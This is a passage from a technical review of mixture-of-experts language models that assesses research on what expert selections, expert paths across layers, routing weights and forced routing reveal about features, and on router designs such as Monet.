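| Model | Experts selected | Possible sets | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.4 trillion | 40.4 |

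By comparison, choosing one of 32 experts carries at most 5 bits. In OLMoE, all 4.4 billion sets of experts are possible in principle, because the centred router has the full 63 independent directions. For every pattern of differences between logits, there is therefore an input that produces it. Real activations may never come near most of those inputs.

A layer reaches the maximum only if every set is equally common. Load balancing doesn't ensure this, because it only evens out how often individual experts are used. Suppose 32 experts form eight fixed groups of four, and the router always selects a whole group. Each expert can still run on exactly 12.5% of tokens, but the router has only eight sets to choose from, so its choice carries at most 3 bits.

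Nuriyev and Kulp, in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, estimated how much gpt-oss-20b uses. For each layer they counted how often each set occurred in a large sample of web text and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{S} p(S) \log_2 p(S)$$

where $p(S)$ is the fraction of tokens for which the router selects the set $S$. The entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, compared with a maximum of 363. The average is 8.6 bits per layer, which is what about 380 equally common sets would carry.

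This shortfall could arise because some experts run more often than others, or because particular experts tend to run together. For example, uneven use alone would reduce the entropy to 9.0 bits if only 12 of the 32 experts ever ran and all 495 possible sets of them were equally common. One could separate the two explanations by comparing the measured entropy with that of randomised sets in which each expert appears as often as it did originally.

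A large number of sets is not evidence of a combination code either. Suppose each of 32 experts detects a different feature and every token has four of those features. All 35,960 possible sets of four experts can occur, but each expert still has a single meaning and the set only lists the features present. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a top-1 model that dedicates one expert to each combination of active features. That model would need 35,960 experts to cover the combinations that top-4 routing covers with 32.

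### Six features under top-2 routing

The three-expert router with six features shows what a set can and can't distinguish. Under top-1 routing, it merged the six features into three pairs. The table gives its selections under top-2, with each feature present alone at strength 1 and the softmax taken over the selected experts:

| Logit column | Selected set | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | Weight of expert 3 |
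|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), "diode" | 1 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | none |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | none |
| (2, 0, 1), "bruise" | 1 and 3 | 0.73 | none | 0.27 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 1 and 3 | 0.27 | none | 0.73 |
| (0, 2, 1), "invoice" | 2 and 3 | none | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 2 and 3 | none | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Top-2 routing sends "bruise" and "diode" to different pairs of experts, but each now shares its pair with another feature. There are only three pairs for the six features, so the pair alone distinguishes no more features than the single expert did.

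The set of selected experts and their weights together distinguish all six features. The rest of the model can use the difference in weights, since the layer's output for "diode" is 0.73 times expert 1's output plus 0.27 times expert 2's output, and these weights are swapped for the feature that shares its set. However, the weights also depend on how strong the features are. If "diode" has strength 1 and the other feature has strength 0.5, the logits are 2.5, 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. "Diode" alone at strength 0.5 gives the same set and the same weights. The weights therefore identify a feature reliably only when few features affect the router at once.

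### A test for a combination code

A set always predicts a feature at least as well as any one of its members, so a combination code needs a stricter comparison. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the router selects expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. An additive classifier gives each expert a fixed number of points for or against the feature and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

The first classifier predicts the feature when its score is positive. A second classifier can also score particular combinations of experts, for instance by adding a term $\beta_{ij} s_i s_j$ for each pair. If the second classifier predicts the feature better on new text, the combinations carry information about the feature that the experts' separate contributions do not.

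The additive classifier must fail if feature A selects experts 1 and 3 on half of its tokens and experts 2 and 4 on the other half, while feature B selects experts 1 and 4 on half and experts 2 and 3 on the other half. Each expert runs on half of the tokens for either feature, so no single expert's selection distinguishes A from B. An additive classifier would have to score both of A's sets higher than both of B's. But A's two scores have the same sum as B's, because each feature's two sets together contain all four experts once. A classifier with terms for pairs of experts separates A from B perfectly.

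Simple conjunctions don't require such terms. In the earlier example with experts for French and for law, the score $s_{\text{French}} + s_{\text{law}} - 1.5$ is positive only when both run, so an additive classifier can recognise French law. It can recognise any single set in the same way, by summing over the set's members and requiring all $k$ of them. In the three-expert example, each set can be identified by the one expert it leaves out.

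Better prediction from combinations of experts would therefore be strong evidence for a combination code, but good additive prediction wouldn't rule out that several experts jointly indicate a feature. One can test for this weaker kind of code by checking whether, when the feature is absent, the experts are rarely selected together even though each is selected often.

The test is practical if it uses pairs of experts, because a layer has only 496 pairs in gpt-oss-20b and 2,016 in OLMoE. With full sets of selected experts, a million tokens would provide only about 28 examples per possible set in gpt-oss-20b, and OLMoE has far more possible sets than tokens. The test would also have to compare occurrences of the same token in different contexts, because the token itself affects both the selected experts and many features. The sets should come from one layer, to separate combinations within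 a layer from those across layers.

No published study appears to have run this test on a trained language model. Existing studies predict tokens, tasks or similarity of meaning from routing, but don't compare combinations of experts with the individual experts in them on the same data.

### Routing patterns as representations

The closest study is by Nuriyev and Kulp, who tried to recover text from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections. They gave a three-layer neural network the unordered sets of experts selected for one token in all 24 layers, without weights or logits. It identified the token 63.1% of the time, from a vocabulary of 201,088. A transformer given the sets for 32 consecutive tokens recovered 91.2% of the tokens.

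Nuriyev and Kulp present the 63.1% as an improvement over earlier attacks that used logistic regression, which is an additive classifier. Since the neural network can use combinations of experts, this would be suggestive if they had trained both on the same data, but they report no such comparison. Even if the neural network did better, the useful combinations could be of experts in different layers. It is also unclear how well the result would carry over to features that depend on context rather than on the token itself. They have released their dataset and code, so one could test for useful combinations within a layer by training logistic regression and a classifier with pair terms on that layer's expert sets.

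Additive prediction already works well for broad categories. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), logistic regression on routing patterns alone identified the type of task with 92.5% accuracy, varying by 6.1 points across five splits of the data, so accounting for combinations of experts could add at most 7.5 points. Tasks usually differ in vocabulary and format as well as content, and the result doesn't show which of these the routing patterns reflect.

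Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used routing weights as embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text so that similar texts have similar vectors. They ran each text through the model, took the softmax weights of every expert in every layer at the last token, and joined them into one vector. For OLMoE, with 16 layers of 64 experts, this vector has 1,024 entries. They compared it with the usual choice, the hidden state of the last layer, on six kinds of task that included classification, clustering and judging the similarity of sentences. They also tried adding the two similarity scores. The table gives the average scores (higher is better), with and without a prompt that asks the model for the sentence's meaning in one word:

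| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | no | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | yes | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | no | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | yes | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | no | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| OLMoE | yes | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Routing weights carry information about meaning, and combining them with the hidden state helped in every case. Li and Zhou conclude that the two are complementary, but one of their measures supports this less than they suggest. Across nine prompts, similarity scores from routing weights and from hidden states had an average correlation of 0.51. Scores from hidden states under two different prompts had an average correlation of 0.52, so changing the prompt altered the scores about as much as switching to routing weights.

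These results don't require a combination code. Li and Zhou measure the similarity of two sentences by the cosine between their vectors, which adds up one product for each expert:

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i(x)\, g_i(x')}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(x') \rVert}$$

Each expert contributes separately, apart from the scaling by the lengths in the denominator. The vector also includes the weights of experts that the router didn't select, so the scores can't show how much information the selected set holds.

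*The Illusion of Specialization* examines groups of experts more directly. It runs OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which it divides into nine domains. For each domain, it averages each expert's softmax weight over the questions, measured at the last token by default. It then finds the experts that rank in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, and keeps those with the best trade-off between a high average rank and a stable rank. It calls these experts a standing committee.

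In the highlighted layers, the committees have two to five members and receive between 29.7% and 70.5% of the total weight. The sets of top-ranked experts also overlap heavily between domains. In OLMoE, the average overlap (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one set) is 0.87, so two domains typically share at least seven of their top eight experts.

A fixed core of experts would greatly reduce the number of combinations available to encode features. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64 experts per token, which allows about 75 million sets, or 26.2 bits. If the four committee members in its layer 19 ran on every token, the router could choose only the other two experts, which would leave 1,770 sets, or 10.8 bits.

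But high average weights don't show that the members are selected together. Four experts could each dominate on a different quarter of the questions and all still rank highly on average. The results may also depend on the last token. Exam questions often end in the same formatting, so the same few experts may dominate at that position without dominating elsewhere. This might explain why the Gini coefficient of the average weights (0 for even use, close to 1 when a few experts receive nearly all the weight) is 0.90, even though OLMoE's training penalized uneven use of experts.

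The same study reports that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" are consistently routed to committee members across domains, while technical terms go to many different experts depending on context. One might therefore look for a combination code in the routing of technical terms, although several separate features could equally well produce such a varied selection of experts.

### How much the other selected experts contribute

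Even if the set of selected experts identifies a feature, the model might not use that information. Each expert computes $E_i(x)$ from $x$ alone, so its output doesn't depend on which other experts run. Only the weights can depend on the rest of the set. The layer adds up the weighted outputs, and any further interaction between them has to happen in later layers. If one expert supplies nearly all of the sum, which other experts were selected can't have much effect.

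*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) argues that the top-weighted expert alone closely approximates the combined output of the selected experts in DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 experts and also has two shared experts. In some layers, the residual stream after adding only the top-weighted expert's output had a cosine similarity as high as 0.95 with the residual stream after adding all six outputs. Reducing the number of selected experts from six to one raised perplexity on English, French and code by only about 5%.

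The cosine similarity is weak evidence, because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose the two expert outputs are each a quarter as long as the residual stream, and both are orthogonal to it and to each other. The cosine similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2} \approx 0.94$$

even though the two outputs have nothing in common. Comparing the outputs without the residual stream would avoid this problem. The small rise in perplexity is better evidence that the model can manage with one routed expert, but it doesn't show that the top expert normally does most of the work.

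Results for OLMoE suggest that a model can do well with one expert per layer even if no expert dominates, because the layer's whole contribution matters little for most tokens. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the selected experts from one layer at a time, starting with the highest-weighted, and measured the loss at 500 token positions. Removing the top expert raised the loss by 0.009 to 0.029 nats in five of the six layers tested. Removing all but the lowest-weighted of the eight raised it by only 0.020 to 0.083 nats in those layers. Most predictions hardly depended on any of a layer's selected experts, including the top one.

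In the last layer, by contrast, removing the top expert raised the average loss by 0.082 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431, so the top expert accounted for about a fifth of the increase. A minority of tokens caused most of this increase. The median increase was still below 0.02, while the 95th percentile was 2.633. For those tokens, several experts do matter together. The last layer may differ partly because no later layer can compensate for the removed experts.

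Several experts could contribute without forming a combination code, for instance by doing similar work. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined whether experts selected together supply different parts of the output, and found that their output subspaces overlapped in six models. It also compared selected experts with rivals, both alongside the other experts actually selected and in other contexts. Selected experts accounted for more of the remaining output than their rivals in all 39 comparisons. This advantage was smaller in the actual context in every comparison, though it should have been greater if the router chose experts to complement one another.

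This counts against the idea that the router selects sets of experts whose outputs cover different directions. The same study also found that experts added later can still be useful, which it attributes to their performing different computations on similar aspects of the token. Overlap between outputs doesn't rule out a combination code, since the router could still select the overlapping experts together only when a particular feature is present.

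### Dictionaries addressed by expert identity

Knowing which experts were selected also helps describe what those experts compute. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained sparse dictionaries on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model that selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. They gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 latents and described each selected expert's output using at most four latents from that expert's dictionary. A token therefore has 4,096 candidate latents and uses up to 32 of them.

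They compared this layout with three controls that use the same number of latents per token. Two have a dictionary for each routing rank, so that the highest-weighted expert always uses the first dictionary, whichever expert it is. The last has 128 dictionaries but reassigns them to experts at random for every sequence. Bistras and Johnson tested each layout both as an SAE, which reconstructs an expert's output from that output, and as a transcoder, which predicts the output from the expert's input. The last two columns give the share of the variance in the weighted expert outputs that each explains:

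| Dictionary chosen by | Stored latents | Candidates per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert identity | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Routing rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Routing rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Random assignment | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Expert identity did best at every checkpoint and with every random seed. The low score of 0.118 is unsurprising, because a randomly assigned transcoder has no information about which of the eight selected experts it has to predict.

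The wide control has as many latents as the expert dictionaries but uses them less efficiently. An expert that ranks first on one token and fifth on another uses two dictionaries, and each must learn that expert's features separately. If a wide dictionary divided its 8,192 latents evenly among the 128 experts, each expert would have only 64. A single dictionary of 65,536 latents for all experts and ranks would be a fairer comparison.

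Part of the advantage also comes from the shape of the experts. An expert's last step multiplies 704 hidden values by a matrix to produce an output with 2,816 components, so all its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the total. Knowing which expert ran identifies that subspace before any training. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that they haven't measured how much of the improvement this explains.

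The same dimensions show why the outputs of co-selected experts may be hard to separate. Eight experts with 704 dimensions each have 5,632 in all, twice as many as the space contains. If each expert used all of its dimensions, up to four could write to entirely separate subspaces, but eight could not. Even someone who knew all eight subspaces exactly couldn't then work out each expert's contribution from the sum alone. In practice, the experts might use far fewer dimensions, and if each used no more than 352, all eight could fit without overlap. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured this either, but the overlap that *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* found in all six of its models makes complete separation unlikely.

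Their results come from one layer of one model, after training on only 10 million tokens, and the wide dictionaries might catch up with more training. They consulted the evaluation text while developing the method and knew the expert dictionaries' scores before they trained the controls. They didn't test whether the latents have recognisable meanings or whether replacing the experts' outputs with the reconstructions preserves the model's predictions.

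Each expert's dictionary is the same whichever seven others run, so the improvement is evidence that individual expert identities are informative, but not evidence about combinations of experts. A modified version could test combinations by choosing each dictionary based on two selected experts. Both experts receive the same $x$, so if their joint selection narrows down which features are present, these dictionaries should explain more of the variance than equally large ones chosen using only one expert.

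## Expert paths across layers

An expert that handles both injuries and electronic components is only one of many experts that a token passes through. The token's whole path through the experts might identify a feature that no single expert identifies. Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than individual experts, but they don't test the idea. Ye and colleagues claim that single experts are polysemantic while paths are monosemantic, which would make the path the natural unit for interpreting these models. Their paths record only the expert with the highest logit in each layer, which in gpt-oss-20b leaves out three of the four experts that run.

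### How routing changes between layers

Ye and colleagues explain the difference between experts and paths by proposing that each layer sorts tokens along a different axis. Suppose one layer sends colons in program code and clock times to expert A, and colons that introduce lists to expert B. The next layer sends colons followed by digits to expert C and all other colons to expert D. The colon in "name: string", a type annotation that tells a program what type of value to expect, goes to A and then D. Neither expert handles only type-annotation colons, but a colon that goes to both must be one. If the second layer had split the colons the same way as the first, its choice would have added no information.

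To look for such a change of axis, Ye and colleagues also trained probes on the visible and blind parts to predict the next layer's top expert. Probes on the visible part are right about 99% of the time for the current layer but only about 35% of the time for the next. Probes on the blind part are right about 65% to 75% of the time for the next layer. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts transform the blind part to prepare the next layer's choice. They also conclude that the visible part contains "almost no information" about that choice, but 35% accuracy is well above the 1% to 3% expected from guessing among 32 to 128 equally common experts.

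The blind part's advantage doesn't require experts to prepare anything. Let $x$ be the activation at one router, $u$ everything the model adds before the next router, and $W'$ the next router's matrix. Leaving out normalisation, the next router's logits are

$$W'(x + u) = W' x_{\text{vis}} + W' x_{\text{blind}} + W' u$$

The current router's visible subspace in gpt-oss-20b has 32 of 2,880 dimensions. If the two routers' rows point in unrelated directions, this subspace contains only about 1% of the squared length of the next router's rows, and the blind subspace contains the other 99%. The blind part would then predict the next choice better than the visible part, even if $u$ were zero. One could measure what the experts contribute by applying the next router directly to $x$ and counting how often this changes the top expert. Labzin and colleagues correctly predicted 70% of OLMoE's selected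 experts from the preceding layer, which suggests that much of the choice is settled one layer ahead.

Ye and colleagues also compared each part of the activation with its counterpart one layer later. The blind parts had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 in most layers, and the visible parts were much less similar. They describe this as a control signal that rotates while content accumulates. But the two visible parts are projections onto different subspaces, so they can differ even when the activation stays the same. For example, if an activation doesn't change between two layers, and the two routers each read a tenth of its squared length along orthogonal directions, the visible parts have a cosine similarity of 0. The blind parts have a similarity of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The measurements are therefore good evidence that successive routers read different directions, but not that the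 model rewrites a signal.

Two orthogonal directions can still carry the same distinction, such as whether a text is code, so the router's choices of expert are more informative. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model with 0.9 billion parameters, 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they relabelled each layer's experts to match the preceding layer's as closely as possible. The top expert then had the same label in consecutive layers for 62% of tokens, compared with about 6% for independent, evenly spread choices. At that rate, each further layer adds at most about 2.4 bits of information to a token's path, compared with 4 bits for independent, evenly spread choices.

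Nuriyev and Kulp's *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* estimates how much information the sets of experts selected in different layers of gpt-oss-20b share with one another. The sets in layers 1 to 7 share a lot, while those in the layers around 11 share less with both early and late layers. Nuriyev and Kulp use these estimates mainly for qualitative comparison. The estimates fit the idea that the middle layers sort tokens in their own way, but the early layers seem to repeat much of one another's sorting.

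### Tokens that share a path

For their most vivid evidence, Ye and colleagues had language models write texts in which colons mark type annotations, introduce lists or separate hours from minutes, then plotted the paths of 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths form visibly different bundles for the three uses. All three plots order the experts the same way, so the layout can't have created the difference. Ye and colleagues don't quantify the difference, but Athmaram and colleagues found that the same model routes the three kinds of colon to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined.

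Context can change which experts a single layer selects. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text, the two uses shared many experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b but fewer in later layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar split for "bank". A single layer might therefore distinguish the three roles of the colon. To support their claim about paths, Ye and colleagues would need to compare paths with the best single layer, but they don't report how well that layer separates the roles.

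In their larger experiment, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They recorded each token's top expert in layers 8 to 16 and grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese word for blood lipids, and a third contains brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They describe these groups as representative of thousands of others, but don't report what share of tokens belongs to such groups or score the groups' coherence.

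Nine layers with 32 experts each allow $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, paths. If paths were assigned at random, only one or two pairs in 10 million tokens would share one, so the existence of groups that share a path shows that routing is far from random. But with so many possible paths, tokens that share one must be very similar in the features the routers use, which makes it less surprising that the groups are coherent. If every token had its own path, every group would be perfectly coherent because it contained only one token, and this coherence would tell us nothing about the model.

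The model that Gu and colleagues trained comes close to this extreme over its full 24 layers. They recorded 6.26 million different paths among 7.18 million tokens, so at least 5.3 million tokens, about three quarters, followed a path that no other token took. Any sample of this size would use only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, a result that Gu and colleagues emphasise. They estimate the paths' entropy at 22.2 bits, close to the maximum of 22.8 bits for 7.18 million tokens. Some of the shared paths have a recognisable role, such as processing punctuation, people's names, expressions of time or verbs like "said". Over nine layers, fewer tokens should have a path to themselves, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many do.

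A single meaning can be spread over many paths, even if each path has only one meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues found that an average of 47% of words in religious contexts had the same top expert in a given layer, compared with 19% of generic words. If routing in each layer were independent, only about one religious word in 900 would follow the most common expert through nine successive layers. The real share is probably higher because routing in neighbouring layers is related. Still, a concept like religion seems to correspond to a loose group of paths, each of which would identify only a small part of the concept's occurrences.

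Much of the variety among paths may also be unnecessary. Gu and colleagues trained a variant of their model in which layers share router weights. They identified the 500 most common paths early in training and allowed only those from then on. The final model averaged 48.9% on eight tasks, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. With only ten paths, it averaged 46.2%.

### Paths compared with simpler explanations

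An earlier study, *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024), compared paths with a simple baseline for predicting a token's part of speech. It ran six models on 5,000 English sentences and trained a small neural network to make the prediction from each token's path. When the path included only the top expert in each layer, accuracy ranged from 72% for OLMoE to 88% for Phi-3.5-MoE. Adding the other selected experts raised accuracy by at most three percentage points. The baseline, which gave each word its most common part of speech, was right 91% of the time.

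Antoine and colleagues point out that the path classifier was not given the word. However, it could have inferred the word from the path, and then the part of speech from the word. This is plausible because Nuriyev and Kulp identified 63% of tokens using only each token's own selected experts. In three of the six models, leaving out the first layers hurt accuracy more than leaving out the last ones, which is also consistent with this explanation because early layers depend most on the token itself. Testing only words with several parts of speech, such as "record", would separate the effect of grammar from that of word identity.

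Ye and colleagues argue that middle-layer paths reflect meaning instead of surface form, but they find that token identity matters for routing in the first and last layers. Nuriyev and Kulp's result doesn't directly contradict this, because they used all 24 layers to recover tokens and haven't tried using the middle layers alone.

The geometric account by Wang and colleagues offers a simple explanation for why tokens that share a meaning can also share an expert path. If a model represents "overseas" and its Chinese translations similarly throughout layers 8 to 16, they will often share a path regardless of what the routers have learned.

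Random routers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose each layer has two experts and a router with random weights. Two activations at an angle $\theta$ select the same expert with probability

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

With independent random router weights in each layer, two tokens whose activations have a cosine similarity of 0.95 go to the same expert in 90% of layers, and two with a similarity of 0.5 do so in 67%. Each expert therefore receives a mixture of similar and dissimilar tokens. Over nine layers, the first pair shares its whole path 38% of the time and the second only 2.6% of the time. The more similar pair is about 1.3 times as likely to share an expert but about 15 times as likely to share a path. Untrained routers can thus produce experts that look polysemantic and paths that look monosemantic, as long as the activations reflect meaning.

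Ye and colleagues made one comparison that bears on this. They used k-means to divide the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters, first by the visible part of their activations, then by the blind part and then by the full activation. They grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters throughout layers 8 to 16 and sampled 100 groups of each kind. After an automated scorer had removed the groups it found uninterpretable, they counted the distinct tokens in samples of ten:

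| Clusters based on | Dimensions | Groups rated interpretable | Distinct tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at most 32 | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 2,848 | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Full activation | 2,880 | at least 95% | 1.4 |

Groups based on the blind part consist almost entirely of one repeated token, while those based on the visible part contain several tokens with a related use. This is the best evidence that the router's directions emphasise what different words have in common. It doesn't support the abstract's claim that the visible part gives "substantially more monosemantic" clusters, because nearly all groups of all three kinds passed as interpretable. A group of one repeated token can also be perfectly monosemantic, for example ten colons that all separate hours from minutes.

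The difference could also come from the number of dimensions, as with the probes for language and token identity. Clusters based on any 32 dimensions might mix more tokens, and Ye and colleagues again did not compare against a random subspace of the same size. Their case would be much stronger if such a subspace gave about 1.4 distinct tokens per group. If it gave about four and the groups were just as interpretable, the router's directions would have no special role.

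Two further controls would help. One would form paths by replacing each router with a random matrix of the same size, applied to the same activations. The other would give the scorer groups of unrelated tokens to check that it rejects them. Gu and colleagues trained a model whose routers kept their random initial weights. It predicted text worse than a model with learned routers (perplexity 16.1 versus 12.9), but they didn't examine whether tokens that shared its paths were related.

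No published work appears to have replicated the path groups. The abstract of Ye and colleagues' paper in the ICLR 2026 listings makes the same claims as the original version and mentions no new control.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B runs. To build a path for a concept or format, they ran a few example tokens through the model, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion, and noted the most common top expert in each layer. While the model generated text, they added a constant $s$, usually 8, to the logit of that expert:

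$$\tilde h_i = h_i + s$$

The router then selected the experts with the eight highest logits as usual, so the target expert ran together with seven others. The control gave the same boost to a randomly chosen expert in each layer.

The intervention doesn't edit the activation, so each expert in a layer receives the same input it would have without the boost in that layer. Any immediate difference in the layer's output must come from which experts run and with what weights. The inputs to later layers can change, because each layer's output becomes part of the next layer's input.

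The format experiment described earlier forced colons in code onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. Digits made up 79% of the output, compared with 2% for random paths. Athmaram and colleagues tried all six ways of moving a colon from one of its three roles to another, and each made the target role's tokens 2 to 40 times as likely as the random path did. But the example outputs from the clock-time path, such as "188108824081", contain no clock times. The forced experts seem to promote digits in general more than clock times.

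To test paths for concepts, Athmaram and colleagues built them from Chinese words, forced the model to follow them in layers 16 to 31, and measured the probability of English words after 60 neutral prompts. The religion path made religious words 7.1 times as likely as the random path did. For a second list of religious words, which they had not used to build the path, the ratio was 12.4. For each list, the effect was positive on at least 54 of the 60 prompts.

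The probability of a religious word rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%. The money path made money words 3.6 times as likely, but they made up only about 1% of the generated text, no more than with the random path. The money path did not increase even the probability of words on a second list of money words.

In a comparison of nine concepts, religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one that didn't extend to its second word list. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Forcing the nature path multiplied the odds of religious words by about 5 relative to the random path, and lowered the odds of nature words by a third. If each path carried the meaning of the tokens that follow it, the nature path should have favoured nature words.

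### Whether the sequence matters or only its members

The religion and clock-time results show that the selected experts can influence the model's predictions, rather than only correlating with the text. Experts matched to the religion experts by how often they run, or by the size of their output, had a much weaker effect on the main word list. But a path is a unit of meaning only if the combination of experts across layers has an effect beyond what each expert contributes by itself, and the experiments don't isolate that effect.

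The forced paths also differ slightly from the paths that Ye and colleagues describe. Athmaram and colleagues chose the most common expert separately in each layer, so few tokens, or none, may naturally follow the resulting sequence. When they increased the boost from 6 to 8, the probability of clock-time tokens rose from 14% to 46%, although the target was already the top expert in every forced layer at the smaller boost. The path, as Ye and colleagues define it, was the same in those layers at both boosts, so the difference must come from the weights given to the experts.

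Athmaram and colleagues gave the religion expert a weight of 0.42, typical of an expert the router itself ranks first, and then rescaled the weights to sum to one. Religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. With a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. A random expert never raised the probability of religious words above its normal level. The expert therefore determines which words become more likely, with the size of the increase depending on the expert's weight.

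Comparing parts of the path with the whole gives a rough idea of whether layers reinforce one another. Forcing the religion experts in one of the two middle windows of eight layers at a time made religious words 3.5 and 8.4 times as likely as the random path did. If the windows' effects were independent and multiplied, forcing both should give a factor of about 29. Forcing all 16 layers gave 7 in one experiment and 20 in another. The settings may not be fully comparable, but there is no sign that the whole path does more than its parts. A cleaner test would combine the religion experts of one window with the money experts of the other and check whether each half keeps its usual effect.

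The results also vary between models:

| Model | Experts selected | Concepts with their own path, out of 6 | Religious words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

In the table, OLMoE has distinct paths for all six concepts but responds less to steering than Qwen1.5-MoE, which has only three. This doesn't support Athmaram and colleagues' claim that concepts are easier to steer in models that give each one its own path. OLMoE's weaker response may be partly because it doesn't rescale the selected experts' weights, so the boost more than doubles their total weight. After Athmaram and colleagues corrected for this, the clock-time path raised the share of digits in OLMoE's output from 4% to 28%, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid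 time. The religion path still didn't make religious words more likely than in the unmodified model.

Forcing an expert to run shows what it can do, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. To test this, Athmaram and colleagues took 64 prompts about religion and removed one religion expert that the router had selected without being forced, in one layer. For comparison, they removed a similar expert that wasn't on the path. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by only 0.26 percentage points more than removing the other expert did, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Other experts may have compensated for the missing one. Removing every expert on a path at once would better test whether the model needs the path, but they leave that to future work.

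## Router designs meant to make selection interpretable

The routers discussed so far were trained to reduce prediction error while balancing the load across experts. Lasy and colleagues found that the experts in such models usually respond to features on several subjects. To make selection easier to interpret, other researchers have tried very small experts that might each hold one concept, reference vectors that show what each expert is for, and a router that tends to select experts with few active neurons.

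### Composing a quarter of a million experts

*Monet* (Park, Ahn et al., 2025) argues that ordinary models have too few experts for each to specialise in a single concept. Its models have 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two halves. In one version, a layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves. Any input half can join any output half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts.

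We can picture these experts as a square grid, with a row for each input half and a column for each output half. Leaving out constant terms, the expert in row $i$ and column $j$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x)$$

where $U_i$ contains the input weights of a few neurons (16 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters), $V_j$ contains their output weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Another version joins the halves side by side, so that each supplies half of the expert's neurons.

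The router finds experts by row and column too. It splits the activation $x$ into two halves, $x'$ and $x''$, and compares them with two lists of 512 vectors called keys. Row $i$ gets the score $r_i = w_i \cdot x'$, and column $j$ gets the score $c_j = u_j \cdot x''$. The router keeps the highest-scoring rows and columns, turns each group of scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies an expert's row weight by its column weight. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so each expert has the effective logit

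$$h_{ij} = r_i + c_j$$

Monet computes all 262,144 logits from 1,024 row and column scores. Adding a constant to every row score, or to every column score, doesn't change which experts are selected, so at most 1,022 independent directions affect the selection. Monet repeats this procedure in 6, 8 or 12 heads, depending on model size, each with its own keys. To save computation, it uses the same selection for four consecutive layers.

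### Whether the keys are polysemantic

Within a head, 512 experts share each row key, and 512 share each column key. If every expert had a different meaning, each key would have to respond to 512 meanings. Those meanings could still be related. For example, the rows could divide tokens by subject and the columns by grammatical role, so that one expert handled medical nouns and another handled legal verbs. But the keys could also be polysemantic, as in this grid of four experts:

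| | Column 1 responds to chemistry and law | Column 2 responds to geography and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 responds to chemistry and geography | chemistry | geography |
| Row 2 responds to law and mathematics | law | mathematics |

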